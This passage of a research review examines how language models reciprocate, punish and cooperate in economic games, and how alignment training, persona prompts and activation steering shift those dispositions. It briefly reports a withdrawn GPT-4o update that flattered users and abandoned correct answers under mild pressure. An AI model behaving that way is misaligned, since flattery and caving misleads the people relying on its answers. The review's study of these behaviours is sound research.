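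That would still be well above the later Claude models, so the model version probably matters too. Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024 and is several generations older than the models Affonso tested. Running it and a recent Claude model through the same tournament would test this, but nobody has done so.

### Asking about each situation separately

All of these rates are hard to interpret because a model whose partner has just defected may also be responding to earlier rounds. Pal and colleagues avoided this problem by describing a single previous round and asking the model for its next move. They asked each of five models for its opening move and for its move after each of the four possible outcomes, repeating each question 50 times. Each set of 50 answers provides less evidence than 50 independent observations would, because the researchers chose settings that make the models' answers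 fairly predictable.

When only the partner had defected, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, while Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 13 times out of 50. When both players had defected, Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 28 times, Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 times and GPT-4o never. Claude Sonnet 4 therefore retaliates once and then offers to start again, a strategy known as Forgiver, while GPT-4o plays grim trigger.

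P(C|D) combines the two situations, so it would hide this difference. Against a partner who always defects, Forgiver cooperates in every odd-numbered round. In a ten-round game, it would cooperate after four of the partner's first nine defections, giving it a P(C|D) of 44%. The later Claude models Affonso tested had values far from 44%, so they were not playing Forgiver.

They may be less forgiving than Claude Sonnet 4, or they may have seemed so because they could see the whole game. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds to Claude Sonnet 4 instead of just the last one, it defected against a partner who had cheated it two rounds earlier, even if both had cooperated in the round since.

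The results for Llama 3.3 70B are harder to reconcile. In Pal and colleagues' study, it always cooperated after mutual cooperation, whereas Affonso found that it cooperated only 14.3% of the time after its partner did. Pal and colleagues always called the cooperative option L and listed it first, which may have raised the model's cooperation. The bar game and the other games that Affonso pooled may have lowered the 14.3% figure. Until someone tests the model with the same game and randomised labels, its "anti-reciprocal" behaviour is doubtful.

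### Punishing without gaining points

Another experiment by Pal and colleagues comes close to separating punishment from self-protection, although they designed it to study what players give up by cooperating. They changed the payoffs so that defecting, compared with cooperating, always earned the player x more points and reduced the partner's score by 10. They varied x from 0 to 10.

When x is 0, a player gets 10 points if the partner cooperates and nothing if the partner defects, whatever the player does. Defecting lowers the partner's score by 10 points but no longer protects the player or earns it anything in that round.

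Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver, a strategy that defects after a partner cheats, at every value of x below 10. It did so even when x was 0 and cooperating did not reduce its own payoff, so its defection looks more like punishment than self-protection. When x was 0, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated whatever had happened before. It became less willing to cooperate after mutual defection when cooperating reduced its payoff, which looks more like self-protection.

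Even this punishment doesn't lower Claude Sonnet 4's own payoff, so it is little evidence about whether the model would accept a lower payoff to punish. It may also be strategic, because a player who expects more rounds can defect now to discourage the partner from cheating again. Researchers could remove that motive by using the same payoffs in a round that both players know is the last, and they could test costly punishment by adding a small charge for defecting.

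## Is alignment training the cause?

Alignment training can change how a language model repays kindness and responds to unfairness, but there is little evidence that it generally makes models more generous and less willing to punish. In the most direct comparison so far, models cooperated less on average after alignment training, but that average is misleading.

### What a causal test needs

Most experiments with economic games use only aligned models, so they can show that GPT-4o gives generously and accepts low offers, but not what caused this behavior. Comparing it with a less generous model doesn't isolate the effect of alignment training, because the two also differ in size, pretraining data and amount of reasoning training. The large shifts in cooperation between model generations are hard to interpret for the same reason.

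A causal test would compare how the same model plays before instruction tuning, after it, and after preference training. The games would also have to measure both how readily the model repays kindness and how readily it punishes. A model that cooperates more in a prisoner's dilemma after training may have become better at repaying kindness, or it may just be kinder to everyone.

Comparisons between base models and their alignment-trained versions are hard to interpret. A base model's choices may not depend on the payoffs, or may just repeat the most common choice in the prompt. If the choices change after training, the model's dispositions may have changed, or its choices may simply have started to depend on the rules. The developers of the best-known models also rarely release base versions, so outside researchers have to use open-weight models.

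### Which version predicts people better?

The largest comparison of base and aligned models, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), tests how well they predict people's choices, not how they play. It covers 120 pairs of models, each a base model and an aligned model from the same developer, and 10,050 decisions that people made in games with several rounds.

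| Game | What the person decided | Decisions | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Whether to accept a division of money that loses value with delay | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy after reading a seller's message | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Whether to accept a price, reject it or trade elsewhere | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-choice games | Which of two actions to take | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
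| **Total** | | **10,050** | **213** | **22** |

The two-choice games were the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave the model the rules and the history of play, then recorded the probability it assigned to each permitted answer. If a model gave "accept" a probability of 0.6 and "reject" 0.3, they counted this as a 67% chance of acceptance. They correlated these predictions with what people did, and the model in each pair with the higher correlation won. They excluded a pair if either model put too little probability on the permitted answers or if both predicted poorly, which left 235 of the 480 comparisons.

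The prompt format doesn't explain the result. Base models still beat aligned models by about 5 to 1 when both received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format that only the aligned models had been trained on. The base models' advantage also grew with model size. In bargaining, the typical gap in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

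The result reversed when there were no earlier rounds to learn from. On 2,416 one-shot games, aligned models won 57 comparisons and base models won 14. Aligned models also won 62 of 90 comparisons on choices between lotteries, which involve no other player. The same reversal appeared within the longer games. In the first round, aligned models won 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8 in the same three games.

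Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment training pushes models towards what people approve of rather than what they actually do. Retaliation is common in long games, and raters may not reward a model for endorsing it. If so, aligned models would match human behaviour less closely once past grievances start to affect how people play.

This supports the claim about reciprocity only indirectly, because a model can predict retaliation badly and still retaliate. Similarly, some models accept low offers themselves even though they predict that people will reject them.

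The measure also can't show that aligned models predict too much kindness. If people cooperate 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in three situations and a model predicts 50%, 70% and 90%, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is 30 points too high. The aligned models mispredicted how choices vary from one decision to the next. They may have failed to predict retaliation, but they may equally have failed to predict gratitude, or that someone who accepted last time will probably accept again. Base models might be better at predicting such repetition because they are good at continuing patterns.

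Textbook knowledge explains the one-shot results better than kindness does. Shapira and colleagues compared the models' predictions with the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Aligned models were closer to it in 59 of 76 pairs. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, so a model that had learned to expect kindness should have moved away from it.

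### When both versions play the games

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) come much closer to a causal test in *Coopshift*. They compared three stages of each of seven model lines: the base model, the model after instruction tuning, and the model after a further stage, usually preference training. Copies of the same model played each other for 200 rounds. Each prompt gave the chance of another round as 99% and showed either the last two rounds or the last 40.

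With 40 rounds visible, base models contributed 58% of the time in the public goods game, and aligned models 37%. The gap was larger in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, in which a player gives up points so that the other two gain some. Base models cooperated 54% of the time in that game, and aligned models 10%. At face value, these results contradict the idea that alignment training makes models generous.

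But the base models differed enormously. The table gives each line's cooperation rate, averaged over the four main payoff settings in each game.

| Model line | Public goods, base | Public goods, aligned | Donation game, base | Donation game, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 100% | 36% | 100% | 5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 99% | 4% | 96% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (aligned version: Tülu 3) | 98% | 30% | 89% | 6% |
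| Mistral 7B (Zephyr) | 48% | 89% | 48% | 15% |
| InternLM2 7B | 37% | 46% | 42% | 35% |
| Qwen3 8B (Nemotron-Cascade) | 16% | 41% | 1% | 3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 10% | 13% | 2% | 1% |

In the public goods game, the average fall in contributions comes entirely from three model lines whose base models contributed almost every time. In the other four lines, the aligned model contributed more than the base model. The donation game result is clearer, since cooperation fell in six of the seven lines.

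Some base models probably cooperate almost perfectly because they continue the pattern of earlier rounds, not because they are generous. When copies of a text predictor see a long list of rounds in which everyone contributed, they are likely to predict another contribution. The same tendency could keep a group of OLMo base models defecting. Payoffs made almost no difference to the three most cooperative base models. Base Llama 3.1 contributed about 98% of the time whether each contributed point returned 0.8 or 0.4 to the player who gave it, while its aligned version contributed 45% of the time at the higher return and 18% at the lower. Some of the apparent loss of generosity after alignment training may therefore be the model starting to respond to the rules.

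Liu, Du and colleagues mainly studied how models react to history. Across the six two-choice games, showing models 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points in instruction-tuned models and 11 points in aligned models. They suggest that when one player defects, the others may see it and defect too, and nobody goes back to cooperating.

If that is the reason, alignment training made these models quicker to stop cooperating or slower to start again, which is the opposite of reluctance to punish. But withdrawing cooperation usually earns a player points in these games, so it is weak evidence of willingness to punish. Better evidence comes from a public goods test in which the prompt announced the last round. Showing models the record of earlier rounds lowered contributions by about 16 points in instruction-tuned models and 12 points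 in aligned models. Contributing less earned the same extra points whether or not the record was visible, so the models must have been reacting to the record. However, the effect varied greatly between model lines, and the record included the model's own past choices as well as its partners'.

Most of the increase in sensitivity to history appeared after instruction tuning. That stage added 6.9 points to the decline, while preference training, the next stage, added 2.8, an amount small enough to be chance. This fits poorly with explanations that blame human raters, since they usually attribute the pattern to preference training.

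*Coopshift* has no ultimatum game and no costly punishment. Its trust game has one investor and two receivers, but the published score averages all three players and so mixes trusting with repaying. In another test, the researchers gave models scripted histories, including one in which only the partners had cooperated and one in which only the model had. The difference in the model's behavior after those two histories would be a good measure of reciprocity at each stage of training, but the published comparison averages over all the histories.

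### Setting the dispositions on purpose

Developers can use training to change how a model treats others. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o, each on 400 worked examples of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. In the "rational" set, the correct answer maximised the player's own expected points. In the "moral" set, it gave equal weight to the player's own points and to what the player would earn if the other player followed the same strategy.

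Lu and colleagues then tested all three versions on that game, as well as on a trust game and an ultimatum game, and compared the versions with 112 people from an earlier experiment. The last two rows of the table are estimates that summarise behaviour across all three games.

| | People | GPT-4o | Rational version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated after the partner cooperated | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
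| Cooperated after the partner defected | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Returned money in the trust game | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Accepted unequal offers | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |
| Accepted 15 points out of 100 | 81% | 54% | 0% | 2% |
| Envy | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Guilt | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

Envy is the weight *a* from the ultimatum game, the cost of being one point behind. Guilt is the matching cost, *b*, of being one point ahead. A player who is ahead and gives away a point loses that point but narrows the gap by two, so the gift is worth it if:

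2b − 1 > 0

The threshold is therefore a guilt weight of 0.5. The original GPT-4o, at 0.61, should share until both players have the same amount, which is what it does in dictator games. After either kind of training, its guilt weight falls below 0.5. This calculation is only approximate because the estimates also include a third weight, for following a rule one would want everyone to follow.

The original GPT-4o looks like a very generous reciprocator here. It returned money almost three times as often as people did, and it nearly always cooperated with a partner who had cooperated but almost never with one who had defected. It was not especially reluctant to punish, rejecting the offer of 15 points 46% of the time, compared with 19% for people. But it lost little by rejecting, since both players still got 10 points, and GPT-4o tends to punish more when it loses little by doing so.

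Training moved repayment in the intended direction, even in the trust game, which was not in the examples. Surprisingly, the few hundred examples also turned a fairly tolerant responder into a strict one, although they were not about punishment. Both versions rejected the offer of 15 almost every time, even though a player who cares only about points should take 15 over 10, and a player following the theory behind the moral version should accept any offer.

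Rejections rose, but estimated envy fell slightly, which on its own would suggest that training had made GPT-4o a little more tolerant of being behind. The envy estimate has to fit 18 scenarios at once, so it can miss a large change in one of them.

So training can set these dispositions, even by accident. That makes it more plausible that ordinary alignment training affects them too, but it doesn't show in which direction. Lu and colleagues started from a model that had already had alignment training, and they trained it on examples of payoff calculations, which have little in common with the ratings people give a chatbot's answers.

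### How alignment training could produce the pattern

#### Raters prefer agreeable answers

If human raters favour answers that please them, preference training should make a model more agreeable, and there is good evidence that it does. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), a collection of case reports on how models misbehave, describes the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The updated model flattered users and abandoned correct answers under slight pressure. Jeong attributes this to training that gave too much weight to users' immediate satisfaction.

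But those answers pleased the user, and the other player in an economic game is not the user. A model trained to please its user might bargain harder on the user's behalf. This mechanism would make models generous to opponents only if their agreeableness extended beyond the user to everyone they interact with, and the GPT-4o update provides no evidence that it does.

#### Training to avoid harm

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and taking points from another player is a mild harm. This might explain why a model accepts a very low offer. It doesn't easily explain why most aligned models pay to punish when an experimenter offers them the option, or why GPT-4o punishes readily as an onlooker. A model can also get better at refusing harmful requests without becoming more reluctant to punish. Lu and colleagues report that their training made GPT-4o much better at resisting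 attempts to extract harmful content and also made it reject more low offers.

#### A narrower range of behaviour

Preference training tends to make a model's answers less varied, and Shapira and colleagues think this explains their results. In the standard theory, training changes the probability of each answer like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Suppose a base model forgives a cheat 60% of the time and retaliates 40%. If forgiving earns 1 more unit of reward than retaliating and β is 0.5, training multiplies the weight on forgiving by about 7.4. Retaliation then falls from 40% to 8%.

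The same arithmetic would raise retaliation from 40% to 83% if raters slightly preferred a model that stood up for itself. Narrowing can therefore explain why a small preference among raters becomes a near-certainty in the model, but not why raters would prefer forgiveness. To find out whether they do, somebody would have to look at what raters choose when the answers describe retaliation.

GPT-4o behaves more predictably than people. Lu and colleagues estimated that its choices contained about a quarter as much noise as people's. In *Coopshift*, however, the most uniform players were base models.

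#### A bias towards doing nothing

People often judge harm caused by acting as worse than the same harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call *omission bias*. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested language models for this bias in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. In their first experiment, they compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. In moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction and did so more often than people.

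An altruist with omission bias, a preference for not intervening, would give generously and seldom pay to punish, but the models don't play this way. Punishing is an action for both victims and onlookers, so the bias should discourage it in both roles. GPT-4o held back only as a victim, and most other models punished in both roles. Comparing models with people also can't show which stage of training strengthened the bias.

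In a second experiment, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that most of the models tended to answer "no" in moral dilemmas, even when rephrasing the question made "no" stand for the opposite action. This habit could also distort results in economic games. Even with no view about fairness or punishment, a model that favors "no" would reject more ultimatum game offers if asked "Do you accept?" and would punish less if asked "Do you want to pay to reduce the other player's points?" GPT-4o was the exception, so this habit can't explain its mixed record.

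### Other explanations

#### The text that models first learn from

Base models are trained on text about gratitude, revenge, tit-for-tat and the ultimatum game. If the pattern comes from that text, it should appear before alignment training.

Jeong ran ten repeated prisoner's dilemmas per model, and the results seem to bear on this question. Copies of Mistral 7B cooperated with each other in every round, as did copies of EXAONE 3.5 8B, from the Korean company LG. Two copies of Llama 3.1 8B both cooperated in only 52.8% of rounds, and one cheated the other in 35.8%. Each Llama player cooperated 71.2% of the time overall. Jeong concludes that cooperation isn't purely a product of human-feedback training and doesn't simply increase with the amount of it.

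That conclusion may be right, but the comparison can't establish it. The three models differed in pretraining text as well as later training, and Jeong had planned but not run a comparison of base and instruction-tuned versions. *Coopshift* includes base versions of two of these models, and their order is reversed. Base Llama 3.1 8B cooperated almost all the time and base Mistral 7B about half the time. The games and prompts were different, and the base models may just have been copying earlier rounds. Still, there is no sign that Mistral's perfect record comes from pretraining.

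#### Reasoning

Reasoning models tend to give less, and they punish less when they are the victims, so reasoning training could be responsible for some of what people attribute to alignment. *Coopshift* provides limited evidence on this from two models, and the results conflict. DeepSeekMath's contributions in the public goods game fell from 36% after instruction tuning to 4% after its last stage, which trained it on mathematics problems. Nemotron-Cascade's average cooperation across five games stayed between 52% and 54% through separate stages of training on mathematics, programming and software repair. The stage just before those, which rewarded it for following instructions exactly, had raised its cooperation from 39% to 53%.

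Reasoning can also change a model's play without any extra training. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had copies of Llama-3-70B play a 50-round prisoner's dilemma. The model cooperated in every round when asked only for an action, but defected almost every time when asked to reason step by step first. Its training was the same in both cases, so a reasoning model's selfish choice may come from thinking about the payoffs at that moment rather than from a disposition it learned in training.

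#### Choices by particular developers

Affonso found that the company that made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model. Anthropic's models, for example, offered 40 to 50% in ultimatum games, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. All of these models have had alignment training, so if alignment training in general produced the pattern, models from different companies should resemble each other more than they do.

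Affonso attributes the differences to each company's training pipeline. That seems reasonable, but a pipeline includes the choice of pretraining text and everything after it. At most, this shows that "alignment training" is too broad a cause, since one company's version may encourage generosity when another's doesn't.

#### Words that prompt a textbook answer

Some cooperation depends on the word "cooperate". In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment, Llama-3-70B and two large Qwen models cooperated in every round when the options were called Cooperate and Defect. Removing the name of the game or rescaling the payoffs made no difference. With neutral labels, the models no longer cooperated automatically. The researchers also generated 48 random games with neutral wording, and none of their four models settled into constant cooperation in any of the dilemmas.

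Alignment training could still be partly responsible, because it may have taught the models that "cooperate" is the good answer. But a model that is generous toward its partner should stay generous when the options have different names. Some models do. When Affonso labeled the options with arbitrary letters, Claude Opus 4.6 still repaid cooperation about 93% of the time. Experiments that use loaded words like "cooperate" will overstate the generosity of models that respond to the word itself.

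### A better experiment

Developers have released the base, instruction-tuned and preference-trained versions of several models, including OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, so an experimenter could properly test whether alignment training causes the pattern. Each version would play the receiver in a trust game, the responder in an ultimatum game, and both the victim and the onlooker in a punishment game. The options would have neutral labels and appear in random order.

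In half the games, the other player would choose how to treat the model. In the other half, a random device would choose, with identical payoffs. This gives two numbers for each version of a model:

K = average return after a chosen transfer − average return after the same transfer by the device

U = punishment rate after a chosen unfair act − punishment rate after the same outcome from the device

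K measures positive reciprocity and U measures negative reciprocity. Plain generosity and a dislike of unequal outcomes should affect both halves equally, so they cancel out. If the claim is right, K should be higher and U lower in the aligned version than in the base version. If both fall, training has made the model less reciprocal overall. If neither changes, the pattern in aligned models has another cause.

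To keep base models from copying, the experimenter should use single decisions instead of long histories and measure the probability of each answer as Shapira and colleagues did. The experimenter should also ask each version of the model simple questions about the payoffs, such as how many points the other player would lose. If a base model can't answer them, its K and U aren't meaningful.

The number of model lines matters more for a precise estimate than the number of games. Results varied so much across the seven lines in *Coopshift* that the extra effect of a long history in aligned models, which averaged 9.8 points, has a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 17 points. A change in U of a few points would be hard to detect without many more lines.

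Even a clear result would not show which part of alignment training was responsible. To find out, a researcher could give two copies of an instruction-tuned model the same preference training, except for a few hundred comparisons about how to treat someone who has cheated. Raters would favour the forgiving answer for one copy and the retaliating answer for the other. Lu and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour with only 400 examples, so an experiment of this size would be cheap to run. It would show how strongly raters' views on forgiveness affect how a model plays games. Researchers could separately study whether raters hold such views, using the preference data that some developers have published.

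## How do persona prompts shift each disposition?

A *persona prompt* instructs a model to act as a particular kind of person or player. Adding one can change how much a model returns in a trust game more than switching models does. Its effect on whether a model rejects unfair offers is harder to predict, partly because a word like "selfish" leaves unclear whether the model should accept a bad offer or punish it.

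### Repaying trust

Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), who ran the trust games with ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard, also told the chatbots to play as selfish or unselfish people. In the one-round game, Claude returned 0% of the available money when playing a selfish person, ChatGPT-4 returned 7% and Bard returned 17%. With unselfish personas, the chatbots returned between 37% and 50%. Changing the persona had 2 to 2.5 times the effect of changing the chatbot.

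Real people differed much less. Selfish people returned 18% and unselfish people 20%, so the chatbots greatly exaggerated the difference.

The unselfish personas may just have been splitting the money evenly. These percentages are shares of everything the receiver holds, including its own starting money. Under the usual rules, a receiver who wants both players to end up with the same amount returns 40% of that total if the sender passed half its money, and 50% if the sender passed everything. Since the chatbots' responses to their partners' actions looked random, the personas probably changed the chatbots' generosity more than their reciprocity.

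In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of characters in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They wrote 20 Portuguese characters, including a trusting psychology student, a car salesman who always thinks of his own profit and a man who retaliates if betrayed. Four small open models played each character for 15 rounds against GPT-4.1 mini.

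Both players cooperated in about 74% of rounds. Altruistic and dutiful characters cooperated most consistently, while two "analytical" characters, a detached reasoner and a risk-taker, exploited their partner most. But two models, phi4 and Ministral 3B, cooperated in every round of most sessions, so the character made little difference for them.

The differences between characters are uncertain, because each model played each character only once at each of two randomness settings. The results for the analytical characters come from 16 sessions. The experiment is also a poor test of retaliation, because GPT-4.1 mini rarely cheated a cooperating partner and so gave the vengeful character few reasons to retaliate.

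### Rejecting unfair offers

*When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah et al., 2025) gave 17 open models five personas for the ultimatum game, ranging from fair and cooperative to ruthless. The personas draw on the "dark factor", a general tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense. Proposers could split €40 evenly or keep €32. Responders had to accept or reject an offer of €8.

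Proposers chose the even split 91% of the time with the kindest persona and 17% with the most selfish one. Responders changed much less. They accepted the €8 in 69% of cases with the kindest persona, 92% with the middle one and 75% with the most selfish one. Eleven of the 17 models accepted at least half the time with every persona.

The personas gave responders conflicting reasons, so this result may not mean that willingness to punish is harder to shift than generosity. The most selfish persona had a reason to accept €8, because it pursued its own interests, and a reason to reject it, because it was willing to harm others. The kindest persona rarely harmed others, which favours accepting, but put fairness ahead of personal gain, which favours rejecting. Proposers had no such conflict, because selfishness and a willingness to harm both favour keeping €32.

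The models responded to this conflict in different ways. Five accepted every offer under every persona. Another five rejected most offers when given the kindest persona. Qwen 2.5 rejected more offers as the persona became more selfish. The average change is small, but some models changed a lot, and in opposite directions.

Ferraz and colleagues also compared the models with 4,166 people who had taken a test of the dark factor. Among human proposers, equal offers fell from 90% in the least selfish group to 34% in the most selfish, a smaller drop than in the models. The comparison for responders is unusable because the paper is inconsistent about whether selfish people were more or less likely to accept unfair offers.

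#### Personas based on real people

Personas that describe a person's attitude to punishment have a clearer effect. Kitadai and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro personas based on 1,000 people in the United States. The full personas contained 21 measures of behaviour, including altruism, reciprocity and willingness to punish, and a shorter version contained six. With these personas, all three models accepted fewer unfair offers, and acceptance rose gradually with the size of the offer, as it does in people.

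The table shows how far each model's choices were from those of people who played the same game. The measure, Wasserstein distance, is roughly how much one distribution would have to move to match another. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

| Model | Role | No persona | 6 traits | 21 traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Responder | 0.289 | 0.137 | 0.090 |
| | Proposer | 1.13 | 0.961 | 0.923 |
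| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Responder | 0.332 | 0.213 | 0.141 |
| | Proposer | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Responder | 0.227 | 0.082 | 0.172 |
| | Proposer | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

With the better persona in each case, the distance from human behavior fell by 58 to 69% for responders and by 14 to 33% for proposers. So personas helped more here with rejecting offers than with making them. Responders' choices didn't necessarily change more, though, because the table measures closeness to people, not the size of the change.

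The personas also partly described the behaviour being tested, so it isn't surprising that the model rejects more low offers when the prompt says that someone is very willing to punish. The experiment shows that these models can follow a description of a punisher, but not that they would infer the same behaviour from someone's job or hobbies.

#### When trait words mislead

Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) tested less direct descriptions in *Assessing Social Alignment*. They used lists of adjectives to set a responder's agreeableness or openness (curiosity and imagination) at one of nine levels. In an earlier human study, people who scored higher on either trait were more likely to accept unfair offers.

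All seven models accepted more offers as agreeableness rose, which matches the human result, but fewer as openness rose, which is the opposite of the human result. In every model except GPT-4, acceptance sometimes moved against these trends from one trait level to the next.

The human evidence on openness comes from a single study, so the mismatch with the models might be due to an unreliable benchmark. But Zakazov and colleagues found another reversal when they simulated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter orders a "teacher" to give someone electric shocks. Agreeable people tend to give stronger shocks, perhaps because they dislike defying the experimenter. Models told to be agreeable gave weaker ones, and GPT-4o always quit before the shocks became visibly painful when it played a very agreeable teacher. The models seem to have taken "agreeable" to mean "good",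 which could also explain why agreeable responders accepted more offers.

#### Greedy players who settle for less

Models can adopt an assigned role but act it out only mildly. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told six models to be greedy, fair or selfless while dividing $10. According to their corrected results from October 2026, greedy proposers chose a greedy opening strategy in 896 of 899 games. But they finished with 60 to 64% of the money on average, less than the 70% or more that the researchers expected.

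Yadav and colleagues suspect that training models to be cooperative makes them play the greedy role less greedily. Bargaining may explain part of the gap, because responders could reject an offer and wait for a better one for up to five rounds. But some greedy proposers asked for less than 70% even in their first offer, before any rejection.

For the same reason, the experiment is weak evidence about punishment. Unlike in the ordinary game, a player who rejected any of the first four offers lost nothing if a later offer was at least as good.

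### Asking about both kinds of reciprocity

*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* (2026) measures positive and negative reciprocity under the same personas, but only through survey answers. The researchers recreated the Global Preference Survey, a survey of economic preferences, by having eight models answer as each of roughly 70,000 real respondents from 74 countries. Each persona included the respondent's age, gender, location and self-rated cognitive ability.

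The survey measures negative reciprocity by asking whether respondents would take revenge and how willing they are to punish someone who treats them or others unfairly, even if they end up worse off themselves. It measures positive reciprocity by asking whether they return favours and how expensive a present they would give a stranger who had helped them.

The models predicted both dispositions about equally well. Within countries, their predictions correlated positively with people's real answers in 85% of cases for negative reciprocity and 83% for positive reciprocity, but the correlations were weak. Across all six preferences in the survey, most of the correlation disappeared once the researchers accounted for age, gender and cognitive ability, so the models were mostly reproducing broad demographic patterns.

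The models did worse at predicting differences between countries. In the original survey, people in countries further from the equator were more willing to punish unfairness, but three of the eight models predicted the opposite. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model given a persona's nationality will punish as people from that country would.

A stated willingness to punish is also different from punishing. A model that rates its willingness at 8 out of 10 might still accept an offer of €8 out of €40. Similarly, GPT-4o's stated minimum acceptable offer seems to differ from what it accepts in practice.

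### Sadness, language and wording

Emotional prompts can shift a model's choices without describing its character. *Sparks of Rationality* reports that sadness made the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B reject more unfair offers and give more in the dictator game. A stronger preference for equal outcomes fits both changes better than general kindness, which should have made the model accept more unfair offers. Anger made the model assign harsher punishments when it was given descriptions of legal cases.

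Prompt language also affected cooperation in an experiment by Daniele Proverbio and others, which Leon and colleagues describe. Four models played the prisoner's dilemma in five languages, and English prompts produced more cooperation than Arabic or Mandarin ones.

The virtual preference survey seems to offer a similar comparison, because GPT-4o mini answered once in respondents' local languages and once in English. In the original survey, women were less willing than men to punish unfairness, by 0.14 on the survey's index. GPT-4o mini predicted a gap of 0.10 in local languages and 0.26 in English. Its predicted gap in positive reciprocity barely changed, from 0.02 in local languages to 0.05 in English.

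But a programming error affected the local-language run. Whenever the model answered 0 on a rating scale, the program treated the answer as missing and repeated the question until the model gave a different number. On the punishment questions, 0 means "completely unwilling", so the error removed the least punitive answers. The researchers fixed it before the English run, so the error, rather than language, may explain at least some of the difference.

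Small choices like these are one reason Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) proposed eight tactics for designing economic experiments with language models. They note that the field has no established guidelines. Without them, researchers can easily mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the persona. For example, a prompt that calls an offer "unfair" may increase rejections whatever persona the model is given.

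### Does one disposition move more easily?

There is no good evidence that persona prompts consistently shift one disposition more than the other. Personas shifted offers much more than rejections in Ferraz and colleagues' experiment, but in Kitadai and colleagues' experiment they brought rejections closer to human behaviour than they did offers. The difference is most likely due to what the personas said. Telling a model to be ruthless makes clear what it should offer but not whether it should accept €8, whereas telling it that it punishes unfairness makes clear that it should reject unfair offers.

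Offers are also a poor measure of positive reciprocity, because a proposer has received no favour to repay. To compare the two dispositions fairly, an experimenter could write one persona that always returns favours and another that always retaliates against insults, with equally strong wording. Each model would play both personas as the receiver in a trust game and as the victim in a punishment game. This would also show whether changing one disposition affects the other.

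Several results suggest that generosity and willingness to reject unfair offers often rise together. In Qwen3-4B, sadness increased both. In Ferraz and colleagues' experiment, the kindest persona made the most even offers and was also the most likely to reject an offer of €8. Zhang and colleagues' intervention on Llama-3.1-8B also raised both generosity and rejection.

Agreeableness is an exception, because it made models more willing to accept low offers. This may reflect the difference between being fair and being nice. A fair player splits money evenly and rejects low offers, while a nice player also gives generously but accepts them. The claim about alignment training describes the nice player, so experimenters who use "fair" and "kind" interchangeably in their personas could easily miss the pattern.

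### Changing the model from the inside

Zhang and colleagues use *activation steering*, which means adding a pattern of numbers to the model's internal state as it processes text. Researchers can adjust the strength of this pattern much more precisely than the strength of an adjective in a prompt.

*Sparks of Rationality* compares steering with emotional prompts. Prompts usually had large effects that were hard to control. When prompted to feel afraid, Qwen3-4B almost never chose a gamble over a guaranteed payment, however good the gamble was. Steering it towards fear also made it more cautious, but it still gambled more often as the potential gain increased. This is closer to how frightened people behave, although steering was less reliable across tasks.

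The two methods also produced different written reasoning. Prompted models reasoned calmly about the emotion they were supposed to have and treated it as a reason for their choice, while the reasoning of steered models sounded emotional itself. In the paper's illustration of prompting, a model works out that it should gamble but decides against it because the user wants it to show fear.

If punishment works the same way, a model told to be angry might reject every offer below half, while one steered towards anger might reject only the lowest offers. Experimenters could test this by varying the offer and the cost of punishment under both methods. A model that punishes just as often when punishment is very expensive is probably following a simple rule about how angry people behave.

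### A suppressed disposition or an act?

If alignment training suppressed a willingness to punish, a persona prompt might bring it back. Or the model might just predict what the character would do and write that.

Cook, Modig and colleagues write in *What Do LLMs Want?* that language models don't want anything, but that learning from human text and feedback gives them tendencies similar to preferences. In that sense, a suppressed disposition could be a way of playing that was common in the base model and became rare after alignment training, rather than a secret wish for revenge.

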